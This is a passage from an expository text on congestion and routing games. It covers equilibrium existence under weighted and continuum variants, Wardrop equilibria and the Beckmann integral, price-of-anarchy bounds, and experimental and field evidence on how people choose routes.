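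A pure equilibrium still exists if link costs never fall as use increases. We can show this by listing all players' costs from highest to lowest and comparing lists in dictionary order, by the first entry that differs. If a player switches paths and cuts their cost from 7 to 6, other players' costs can rise only on links that the player joins, and none of those links costs more than 6. For example, the costs of three players might change from (9, 7, 4) to (9, 6, 6). The new list comes earlier in dictionary order, although the sum has risen from 20 to 21.

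Every improvement step moves the list down in this order, so the finite improvement property holds even without an exact potential. The argument allows unequal weights as long as each link has the same cost for all its users. It also covers weighted players who each choose a single link, because a player's only link is also their worst.

### A continuum of players with unequal effects

In October 2026, Dupont and colleagues published results on games with a continuum of players, each too small to affect congestion alone. Each player chooses one resource, and some contribute more to congestion than others, as when electric cars with different energy needs choose between charging stations.

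When players contribute unequally to congestion, an exact potential generally does not exist. If congestion at each resource depends on a single total, such as the energy its users need, a weighted potential exists. One can find it by multiplying each player's cost by that player's contribution to the total.

With whole players, this method works only for affine costs. Here costs can have other shapes because a player's own contribution doesn't noticeably change the load. If a player contributes u to the total, their effect on another player's cost is proportional to u. Multiplying that effect by the other player's contribution v gives a result proportional to u·v, whichever player affects the other.

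If congestion depends on several independent totals, such as energy needed and time spent at the charger, no such multipliers exist in general. Dupont and colleagues still proved that a pure equilibrium exists if certain continuity conditions hold and only a negligible share of players can be indifferent between two resources. They add random noise to each player's costs, use a fixed-point theorem to find an equilibrium, and then let the noise shrink to zero. If costs depend on finitely many totals and never fall when one of them rises, the equilibrium is unique. The theorem does not cover paths that share some of their links, because each player chooses a single resource.

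### What each change does

In this table, "none in general" means that some games of the kind have no exact or weighted potential.

| Change to Rosenthal's model | Potential | Pure equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| A player controls several whole vehicles, affine costs | Exact | Always exists |
| A player controls several whole vehicles, other costs | None in general | May not exist |
| Players divide their flow freely, affine nondecreasing costs | Exact | Always exists |
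| Players divide their flow freely, other convex nondecreasing costs | None in general | Always exists |
| Unequal weights, affine costs | Weighted | Always exists |
| Unequal weights, exponential costs with a common base | Weighted | Always exists |
| Unequal weights, other costs | None in general | May not exist |
| Unequal weights, single links, nondecreasing costs | None in general, but a sorted list of costs falls | Always exists |
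| Own cost functions, single links, nondecreasing costs | None in general | Always exists |
| Own cost functions, general networks | None in general | May not exist |
| Fixed personal charges added to a common cost | Exact | Always exists |
| Only the worst link counts, nondecreasing costs | None in general, but a sorted list of costs falls | Always exists |
| Continuum of players with unequal effects, one total | Weighted | Exists under continuity and no-tie conditions |
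| Continuum of players with unequal effects, several totals | None in general | Exists under continuity and no-tie conditions |

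## Replacing whole travellers by continuous flow

Before Rosenthal, traffic researchers mostly used the continuous-flow model, in which a link can carry a fractional flow, such as 2.7 units, and one traveller switching routes does not change any link's cost.

### Wardrop's condition and the Beckmann integral

The model grew out of road planning. To judge a new road, planners have to predict how much traffic it will attract. In the early 1950s, they usually guessed the speed on the new road and assigned every vehicle to its quickest route. But the traffic that moves to a new road slows it down, which can change which route is quickest. In 1952 Wardrop, in *Some Theoretical Aspects of Road Traffic Research*, proposed two criteria for dividing traffic between routes:

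1. All the routes in use take the same time, and no unused route would be quicker.
2. The average journey time is as low as possible.

Wardrop considered the first criterion quite likely in practice, because traffic might settle into a state in which no driver can save time by changing route. This state, now called a Wardrop equilibrium, corresponds to a pure Nash equilibrium in Rosenthal's game. The second criterion corresponds to the lowest total cost.

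Wardrop worked out both criteria for separate routes between two points, but found networks much harder. Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten solved the network problem in their 1956 book by minimising a single function. For fixed amounts of traffic, the function is

B(x) = sum over links e of the integral of c_e(t) from t = 0 to t = x_e,

where x_e is the flow on link e. To see why this works, move a small amount of flow δ from route p to route q. B changes by about δ times the difference between the cost of q and the cost of p. If q cost less than p, the move would lower B, so at the minimum no route in use costs more than an alternative. If costs never fall as flow increases, B is convex, and every Wardrop equilibrium minimises it.

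The book mainly dealt with travellers who might stay at home if the trip cost too much. According to *A Retrospective on Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten's Studies in the Economics of Transportation* (Boyce, Mahmassani and Nagurney, 2004), the book discussed fixed demand but did not formulate it mathematically. It also contained no algorithm, because Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten thought computers were still too primitive.

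### Rosenthal's sum as an integral

Rosenthal pointed out that his potential equals the Beckmann integral of suitable step functions. Each link e costs c_e(1) for any flow above 0 and up to 1, c_e(2) for any flow above 1 and up to 2, and so on. Each step is one unit wide, so the area under the first three steps is c_e(1) + c_e(2) + c_e(3).

With a smooth cost function, Rosenthal's sum and the integral differ slightly. If 40 vehicles use a link that costs 10 + k, the sum is 1,220 and the integral is 1,200. When costs never fall with use, the gap on a link is at most c_e(x_e) − c_e(0), because each unit of flow adds no more to the gap than the cost rises over that unit.

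The continuous model can still split travellers when link costs are step functions. If one traveller can take either of two links that cost 1, sending half the traveller down each gives the same integral as sending the whole traveller down one. When travellers have different endpoints, minimising the integral may even require splitting some of them.

### The cost of half a traveller

Rosenthal's objection to the continuous model does not apply if the model's solution assigns each traveller to a single path. If costs never fall with use, that solution is a pure Nash equilibrium, since the other paths are no cheaper and switching to them cannot make them cheaper. In his six-link example, the equilibrium with costs (1, 1) also solves the continuous problem. But if the solution splits travellers between paths, it is not clear what the costs of fractional flows mean, or in what sense the solution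 approximates a real equilibrium.

He illustrated the first difficulty with one traveller and two links, where the cost of each link is the square root of its flow. A whole traveller has a cost of 1 on either link, so both choices are equilibria. The Beckmann integral is about 0.67 if the traveller takes one link and 0.47 if half the traveller takes each. The continuous model minimises this integral, so it splits the traveller equally, and the cost on each link is √0.5, or about 0.71.

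If the costs are travel times, both halves arrive after 0.71 time units, so the longest and average times are both 0.71. The sum of the two times is 1.41, which is more than the traveller would need on one link. None of these is the time of a trip that the traveller could make. The continuous solution also doesn't always minimise the longest or the average time, as Braess's paradox shows.

### Six travellers and a shared link

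Rosenthal's second example shows that the continuous model can also get the traffic on a link badly wrong. Six travellers start at S, each with a different destination. Each can take a private direct route, which costs 40 times the square of its flow, or go through point A. The link from S to A costs 7 plus its flow, and the links from A to the destinations are free.

In the continuous model, each traveller sends half a unit by each route. Each direct route then costs 40 × 0.25 = 10, and the shared link, with a flow of 3, costs 7 + 3 = 10. If the travellers are indivisible, all six use the shared link at a cost of 13 each, because a direct route would cost 40. This is the only equilibrium, so the continuous model predicts half the true traffic on the shared link.

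Rosenthal thought the approximation might be good enough for many practical purposes but warned against rounding its results to nearby whole numbers. Here every traveller is split exactly in half, so rounding does not determine which route to choose.

The error depends on the size of the travellers. Suppose we replace each one by several smaller, independent travellers who share a destination and add up to one unit. The game still has only one equilibrium flow on the shared link:

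| Travellers per destination | Size of each | Flow on the shared link |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 3 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 4 |
| 5 | 1/5 | 3.6 |
| 11 | 1/11 | 3.27 |
| 101 | 1/101 | 3.03 |

If the number of travellers per destination is even, half of them take each route and the continuous model is exact. If it is an odd number m, the leftover traveller takes the shared link, and the flow there is 3 + 3/m instead of 3. The error therefore shrinks as each traveller carries less flow, but not steadily, because it is zero for every even number.

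### Uniqueness and computation

Continuous flow removes much of the ambiguity about which equilibrium will occur. *Wardrop Equilibria* (Correa and Stier-Moses, 2010) explains that if link costs never fall with flow, each link has the same cost in every Wardrop equilibrium. Total cost is also the same, so the price of anarchy equals the price of stability. If costs strictly rise, the flow on each link is unique too, although different combinations of routes may produce it. Rosenthal's six-link game has equilibria with total costs of 2 and 3, but only the first is a Wardrop equilibrium. In the second, player 2 has a cost of 2 while the other route costs 1 at its current load. A whole player would raise that cost to 4 by switching, but a negligibly small one would leave it at 1 and so would gain.

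This uniqueness depends on costs that don't fall with use. Suppose six units of traffic can use two services, each of which costs 10 minus its flow. An even split is a Wardrop equilibrium, because both services cost 7 and no single traveller can change either cost. But it maximises the Beckmann integral instead of minimising it. With six whole travellers, an even split is not an equilibrium, since anyone who switched would lower their cost from 7 to 6.

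The continuous model is also easier to solve. When costs never fall, minimising the Beckmann integral is a convex problem, so a search cannot get stuck at a local minimum. The traditional algorithm is the Frank–Wolfe method:

1. Start from any flow and calculate the link costs.
2. For each pair of endpoints, find the cheapest route at these costs, and construct a second flow that sends all the traffic along these routes.
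3. Mix the two flows in the proportion that gives the lowest Beckmann integral.
4. Repeat from the new flow until the routes in use cost almost the same as the cheapest ones.

If all the traffic in the six-traveller network starts on the shared link, the direct routes are empty and have zero cost, so the second flow puts everyone on them. The best mixture is half of each flow, which is the equilibrium. On larger networks, the method tends to zigzag near the solution, but Correa and Stier-Moses report that most commercial software used it. The work in each round depends on the network and the number of endpoint pairs, not on the number of travellers. For whole travellers with different endpoints, finding a pure equilibrium is PLS-complete.

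### From 5/2 to 4/3

The worst-case inefficiency is also lower with affine costs, where the total cost of a Wardrop equilibrium is at most 4/3 of the optimum, compared with 5/2 for whole travellers. Roughgarden and Tardos (2001) proved the 4/3 bound in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?*, and Correa and Stier-Moses present a shorter proof. Let x_e be the equilibrium flows and y_e the optimal ones.

1. At the equilibrium's link costs, all traffic already uses the cheapest routes. Sending it along the optimal routes at those same costs would not be cheaper, so C(x) ≤ sum of y_e·c_e(x_e) over all links.
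2. Split each term into y_e·c_e(y_e) and y_e·[c_e(x_e) − c_e(y_e)]. The first parts add up to C(y), the optimal total cost.
3. With affine costs, the second part is a_e·y_e·(x_e − y_e). This is at most a_e·x_e²/4, and so at most a quarter of the link's total cost in equilibrium.
4. Therefore C(x) ≤ C(y) + C(x)/4, which gives C(x) ≤ (4/3)·C(y).

The proof of the 5/2 bound starts the same way, but it has to use the cost at x_e + 1, because a whole traveller who switches adds one unit of flow to each new link.

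*Approximation and Convergence of Large Atomic Congestion Games* (Cominetti, Scarsini and colleagues, 2020) uses a network where the ratio of equilibrium cost to the lowest possible cost reaches 4/3. The network has the same shape as the earlier one with points S, X, Y and T. Links S–X and Y–T each have a cost equal to their flow, S–Y and X–T cost 1, and X–Y is free. One unit of traffic travels from S to T. In equilibrium, all of it takes S–X–Y–T at a cost of 2, but if half took S–X–T and half took S–Y–T, the cost would be 1.5.

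The gap between the two models widens as costs get steeper. Here are the worst-case ratios for polynomial costs with nonnegative coefficients, with the continuous values calculated from a formula of Roughgarden's that Cominetti and colleagues quote:

| Highest power in the costs | Whole travellers | Continuous flow |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (affine) | 2.5 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 9.6 | 1.63 |
| 3 | 41.5 | 1.90 |
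| 4 | 268 | 2.15 |

The four-player network that reaches 5/2 helps explain the difference. In its bad equilibrium, player 1 has a cost of 3 and cannot gain by taking the direct link, because switching would raise that link's cost from 2 to 3. If two half-size travellers replaced player 1, either could lower their cost to 2.5 by switching. The bad equilibrium therefore depends on travellers who are large compared with the traffic around them.

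Even with continuous flow, no single bound on the ratio of equilibrium cost to optimal cost holds for all link costs. If one link costs 1 and another costs the n-th power of its flow, the ratio grows without limit as n increases. However, Roughgarden and Tardos proved that if link costs never fall as flow increases, the equilibrium costs no more than the optimum for twice as much traffic.

### When the approximation becomes good

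The formula C_i(s) = Φ(s) − Φ(s without player i) suggests why the two models converge. If there are N players of size 1/N, and link costs depend on the share of players using each link, then Φ/N approaches the Beckmann integral as N grows. The difference in the formula becomes the rate at which the integral rises as flow joins a path, which equals the path's cost.

Sandholm (1997), in *Potential Games with Continuous Player Sets*, proved a general result for identical, anonymous players. If the rescaled potentials of a sequence of finite games converge closely enough, the payoffs converge too, and the limit is a potential game with a continuum of players. Sandholm concluded that analytical convenience can decide the choice between the finite and continuous models. But Cominetti and colleagues point out that the result does not address whether the equilibria converge.

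Their own theorem applies to a fixed network with continuous, nondecreasing costs. As the largest traveller's weight shrinks to zero and the total demand between each pair of endpoints converges, the loads in any sequence of equilibria, pure or mixed, get arbitrarily close to Wardrop equilibrium loads. Travellers can have different weights, so the theorem also covers games without a potential or a pure equilibrium.

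The proof has two parts. First, the effects of randomising average out. If 100 drivers toss coins to choose between two roads, the number on each road has a standard deviation of 5, or 5% of all drivers. With 10,000 drivers, it is 50, or 0.5%. Second, a traveller who switches changes each load by no more than their own weight. As that weight approaches zero, the condition for a Nash equilibrium becomes Wardrop's.

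Each traveller has to be small compared with the demand between their endpoints, and a large total number of travellers doesn't guarantee this. A thousand separate copies of Rosenthal's six-traveller network would have 6,000 travellers, and the continuous model would still predict half the true traffic on every shared link. Similarly, a city can have a million drivers and still have many pairs of endpoints with only one or two.

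Cominetti and colleagues also bound the error. If the slopes of all link costs stay between two positive limits and do not change too abruptly, the typical (root-mean-square) error in a link's load is at most a constant times the square root of the largest weight. Halving this bound therefore requires travellers a quarter of the size. For two identical roads whose costs equal their flows, the bound is about 19% of total traffic with 100 equal travellers and 1.9% with 10,000. Actual errors can be much smaller, as in the example of the coin-tossing drivers, and Cominetti and colleagues know of no example that reaches the bound.

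The constant grows without limit as costs become nearly flat, and a version of one of their examples shows that the error can grow too. Drivers from two towns can reach a city by a shared bridge or by their own town's bypass. The bridge costs 1 per driver on it. Each bypass and each town's access road to the bridge costs 0.01 per driver. Town 1 has 2,650 drivers and town 2 has 2,703.

| | Wardrop equilibrium | One equilibrium of whole drivers |
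|---|---|---|
| Town 1's drivers on the bridge | 0 | 25 |
| Town 2's drivers on the bridge | 26.5 | 1 |
| Total on the bridge | 26.5 | 26 |

The continuous model predicts the total traffic on the bridge and most drivers' costs well, but it is wrong about who uses the bridge. This error would hardly affect a planner who only needs travel times, but it would lead a planner deciding which access road to widen to choose the wrong town's road.

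As the number of travellers grows, the price of anarchy and the price of stability converge to their common value in the continuous model. In the network that reaches 4/3, the best equilibrium is optimal with two travellers, but its total cost is 1.21 times the optimum with four, 1.27 times with ten and 1.33 times with a hundred, by which point the inefficiency is practically unavoidable.

Cominetti and colleagues found a different limit when every car keeps its full size but is on the road only with a small probability. As the number of potential drivers grows and this probability shrinks, the loads stay random and approach Poisson distributions. If a link carries 100 cars on average, its load then has a standard deviation of 10. The average loads form a Wardrop equilibrium, but for modified costs, because a driver still adds a whole car to the road. If a link's cost equals its load, a driver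 who uses it faces an expected cost of 1 + x, where x is the average load. The ordinary continuous model leaves out the 1, which matters mainly on quiet roads.

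## Comparing the predicted equilibrium with observed route choice

Laboratory experiments can check whether people reach a pure equilibrium, because the experimenter sets the link costs and the number of players and so knows the equilibrium in advance. On real roads, researchers have to estimate the costs and see only part of the traffic, but they observe trips that people make for their own reasons.

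### Two roads for 200 rounds

In *Commuters route choice behaviour*, Selten, Chmura and colleagues (2007) had 12 groups of 18 students choose between a main road and a side road 200 times. With k players on a road, travel time was 6 + 2k on the main road and 12 + 3k on the side road. In each round, a player earned 40 points minus their travel time. Each point was worth 1.5 pfennigs, so a player would have earned 43 marks in about 90 minutes, including fixed payments, if play had stayed in equilibrium throughout.

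In a pure equilibrium, 12 players take the main road and 6 take the side road, and each trip takes 30 units of time. A player who switched alone would need 33 on the side road or 32 on the main road. No other split is stable. With 11 players on the main road and 7 on the side road, for example, the side road takes 33, and a player who switched to the main road would need 30. The game has 18,564 pure equilibria, which differ only in who takes the side road.

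Six groups learned only their own travel time after each round, and the other six learned the times on both roads:

| | Pure equilibrium | Symmetric mixed equilibrium | Observed, own time only | Observed, both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average number on the side road | 6 | 5.72 | 5.98 | 6.06 |
| Standard deviation between rounds | 0 | 1.98 | 1.78 | 1.67 |
| Players switching per round | 0 | 7.8 | 4.82 | 4.27 |

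The average loads match the pure equilibrium almost exactly, but the groups never settled into an equilibrium. Even after 200 rounds, the number of players on the side road kept fluctuating, and about a quarter of the players switched roads each round. The mixed equilibrium doesn't explain this either, since it predicts 72% more switching than Selten and colleagues observed. They describe the behaviour as fluctuations around the pure equilibrium. These fluctuations made the average trip roughly 0.8 units longer than the 30 units predicted at equilibrium.

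In every group, players who switched more often tended to earn less. Gaining from a switch was hard partly because everyone chose at the same time. If seven players are on the side road, one who leaves alone saves 3 units, but if two leave, each saves only 1, and if three leave, each loses 1. The stakes were also low, as 3 units were worth 4.5 pfennigs.

Selten and colleagues classified 44% of the players who ever switched roads as direct responders, who tended to switch after a bad trip. Another 14% were contrary responders, who tended to switch after a good trip, perhaps because they expected the same road to attract a crowd. The rest showed no strong tendency.

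A simple simulation produced similar averages and fluctuations. Its 18 players all started alike and chose among four rules: always take the main road, always take the side road, respond directly, or respond contrarily. Players were more likely to reuse a rule the more it had earned them. So a group can come close to the equilibrium loads on average without anyone working them out. The match is only modest support for the simulation as an account of how people think, because Selten and colleagues tried 12,100 combinations of starting values and only one fitted all their measures.

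The logit rule, under which players sometimes choose a worse path, fits less well. With enough noise to produce fluctuations this large, it predicts an average of about eight players on the side road, because noise moves the split towards nine and nine. However, the rule assumes that players revise their choices one at a time, and these players did not.

### Adding a link that makes everyone slower

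Braess's paradox is a harder test, because adding a link leaves every player worse off at equilibrium. Rapoport, Kugler and colleagues (2009), in *Choice of routes in congested traffic networks*, tested it with groups of 18 travelling from O to D. On links O–A and B–D, each player's cost was 10 times the number of users, so with 9 users it was 90 each. Links A–D and O–B always cost 210. The experimenters then added or removed a free link from A to B.

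Without the link, 9 players take O–A–D and 9 take O–B–D, at a cost of 90 + 210 = 300 each. With the link, everyone takes O–A–B–D and pays 180 + 180 = 360:

| | Without A–B | With A–B |
|---|---|---|
| Players on O–A–D, O–B–D and O–A–B–D | 9, 9 and none | 0, 0 and 18 |
| Cost per player | 300 | 360 |
| Cost after switching alone | 310 | 390 |
| Total cost | 5,400 | 6,480 |
| Rosenthal potential | 4,680 | 3,420 |

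The new route is each player's best choice whatever the others do. A player on O–A–D can replace the last link, which costs 210, with A–B–D, which costs at most 180 even if all 18 players use it. A player on O–B–D can replace the first link in the same way. As in the earlier example with a main road and a back road, the potential falls while total cost rises.

The paradox depends on the amount of traffic. With 10 players, the link would cut everyone's equilibrium cost from 260 to 200.

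*Effects of Prior Investment and Personal Responsibility in a Simple Network Game* (Aoki, Ohtsubo and colleagues, 2007) describes the design and results reported in a draft of Rapoport and colleagues' paper. Three groups of American students played 40 rounds without the link and then 40 with it, and three groups did the reverse. After each round, players saw how many had taken each route. They received 420 points per round minus their travel cost, so the equilibrium payoff was 120 without the link and 60 with it.

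Without the link, an average of nine players took each route. With it, every player in all six groups was taking O–A–B–D by round 40. The order of the two networks made no difference. Gisches and Rapoport (2012), in *Degrading network capacity may improve performance*, add that traffic varied from round to round and that this variation shrank only slowly.

These groups settled down when the students in Bonn did not because the extra link makes one route always best, so a player doesn't have to guess what anyone else will do. With two roads, the best choice depends on what the others choose, and the players have to divide themselves between the roads without communicating. The Braess experiment therefore shows that people learn to take a route that is always better for them, even when the group suffers, but it is weaker evidence that they can coordinate.

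Aoki and colleagues repeated the experiment with eight groups of 18 students in Japan, who played 40 rounds without the link, 40 with it and 40 without it again. In the two control groups, the average cost rose from 304 to 353 when the link opened, compared with a predicted rise from 300 to 360. A few players kept using the old routes until the end, which held the average below 360.

Before trying the link, 83 of the 144 students said they would prefer the network that included it. After 40 rounds, only 10 did. Most had evidently not foreseen the equilibrium, but they learned from experience that the link was bad for them. Even so, no student could do better by switching routes alone, since a student who did would have lost another 30 points.

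The paradox looks larger when measured by payoffs than by travel costs. The experimenters subtracted costs from a fixed 420 points, so a 20% rise in cost halved the American students' equilibrium payoff. The experiment shows which routes the players chose under these incentives, but not how strongly commuters would react to a trip that took 20% longer.

### A larger network with less information

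The equilibrium may be easy to spot with so few routes, so Gisches and Rapoport tested a network with more. Ten groups of 18 students at the University of Arizona first played 60 rounds with six routes, then 60 rounds with four. In the four-route network, two routes each cost 130 plus 20 per user, and the other two each cost 130 plus 10 per user. In equilibrium, 3 players take each of the first two routes and 6 take each of the other two, so every player's cost is 190.

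Two free links create two new routes by joining the congestible halves of the old ones. Each congestible link costs a player 20 times its number of users on the first new route, and 10 times its number of users on the second. In equilibrium, 6 players take the first and 12 take the second, and each player's total cost is 240. Nobody uses the old routes, because switching to one would raise a player's cost to at least 250.

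Half the groups saw everyone's choices and payoffs after each round. In the other half, players saw only how many people had used their own route and what they themselves had earned. Players received 290 points per round minus their travel cost, and the experimenters paid them a dollar per 60 points for 12 rounds drawn at random. These are the averages for the last ten rounds on each network:

| | Equilibrium | Full information | Own route only |
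|---|---|---|---|
| Four routes: players on the two steeper routes | 6 | 6.5 | 6.3 |
| Four routes: players on the other two | 12 | 11.5 | 11.7 |
| Four routes: cost per player | 190 | 199 | 195 |
| Six routes: players on the four old routes | 0 | 2.2 | 3.1 |
| Six routes: players on the steeper new route | 6 | 5.3 | 5.0 |
| Six routes: players on the other new route | 12 | 10.5 | 9.9 |
| Six routes: cost per player | 240 | 236 | 235 |

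The paradox appears here too, although some players still used the old routes after 50 rounds. With full information, 43 of the 90 players never used them in the last ten rounds, and another 17 used them at most twice. Gisches and Rapoport suggest that the others may have hoped to lead the group back to the old routes. In equilibrium, going back would also cost a player only 10 points, or 17 cents if the experimenters drew that round for payment.

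Again, the average loads closely match the prediction even though individual players behaved very differently. In one typical group, one player stayed on a single route for all 60 rounds on each network, while four others switched almost every round.

### Does more information help?

Players who saw only their own route earned 11.3% more than fully informed players on the six-route network and 2.8% more on the four-route network. On the six-route network, they were slower to switch to the routes that made everyone worse off. In Selten and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, telling players the time on both roads slightly reduced fluctuations and raised earnings.

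The effect of information may also change with experience. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Congestion Information and Efficiency* (Noussair and Qiao, 2025), telling all players about congestion was counterproductive at first. In the long run, the players adapted, and informing some or all of them led to better outcomes than informing none.

Information can also make behaviour harder to model. *Statistical Inference of Day-to-Day Traffic Dynamics* (2026) fits a learning model to earlier laboratory data. When participants had no travel information, the model captured most of the daily variation in the number of people on each path. It performed worse when they had information, possibly because they also learned during a trip, whereas the model updates their beliefs only between days.

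*Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) compares people with AI agents on two identical roads. If a share p of the travellers uses one road, the average travel time is

60 + 160·(p − 1/2)².

With 20 travellers, the equilibrium is an even split, and each trip takes 60 minutes. A split of 12 and 8 raises the average to only 61.6 minutes, but if everybody takes the same road, each trip takes 100 minutes. Given the same warning, people tended to take the road that had been less crowded in the previous round, while AI agents tended to avoid it.

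If all 20 travellers always took the road that was less crowded in the previous round, they would all switch roads together every round, like the two drivers who switch every day. Each road would still carry 10 travellers on average, exactly as in equilibrium. Average loads are therefore not enough to show that a group is near an equilibrium. One also has to look at each round separately, as Selten and colleagues did.

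### Students travelling to school in Singapore

*Routing Games in the Wild* (Monnot, Benita and Piliouras, 2017) analyses the morning trips that 15,875 students in Singapore made to 89 schools by car, bus or train. The students carried sensors that recorded their location every 13 seconds for up to four days.

Of the 9,352 students with at least two recorded mornings, 62% always used the same main mode of transport. Among these, about 94% also kept the same route. Their choices were far more stable than those in Bonn, where about a quarter of the players switched every round. But bus and train passengers can't choose a new road each morning, and a few days is too short a period to observe slow changes. People can also keep using a route out of habit when a faster one is available, so stability alone doesn't show that the traffic is in a Nash equilibrium.

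To look for faster alternatives, Monnot and colleagues compared students who lived within about 400 metres of each other, went to the same school, left within the same 20 minutes and used the same type of transport, public or private. They measured how much longer each trip took than the fastest one in its group. Leaving out the fastest students, the median gap was 4 minutes 40 seconds and the mean was about 6 minutes, on trips that averaged around 29 minutes. For 95% of students, the gap was at most 22 minutes.

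These gaps are too large to confirm an equilibrium in travel times, but they don't rule one out. Differences in walking distance or waiting time could explain some of them, and students may prefer a slower route that is cheaper or that they can share with friends. On the other hand, the comparison misses any faster route that nobody in the group used.

Monnot and colleagues also checked whether the fastest student in a group stayed the fastest on other days. This happened in 113 of the 230 groups they could follow, which they take as a sign of consistency. But in a group of two observed on two days, the same student would be fastest both times half the time by chance, and most of the groups were probably very small.

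The recorded trips took 1.34 times as long as they would have in free-flowing traffic. Monnot, Benita and Piliouras (2022) call this ratio the Free-flow Index in the journal version of the study. No assignment of routes could make the trips faster than they would be on empty roads, so the ratio is an upper limit on the inefficiency that the price of anarchy measures. This limit is well below the worst case of about 2.15 for continuous flow with costs of degree four.

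However, the figure of 1.34 combines two very different groups. The ratio was 1.18 for public transport and 1.86 for cars, and only the second is much use for studying how drivers choose between congested roads. Even 1.86 doesn't show that drivers chose badly, because a road with too many cars is slow however well drivers divide themselves between routes. To separate the effect of route choice from that of traffic volume, researchers would need each road's cost function and the rest of the traffic on it, which the students' sensors did not record.
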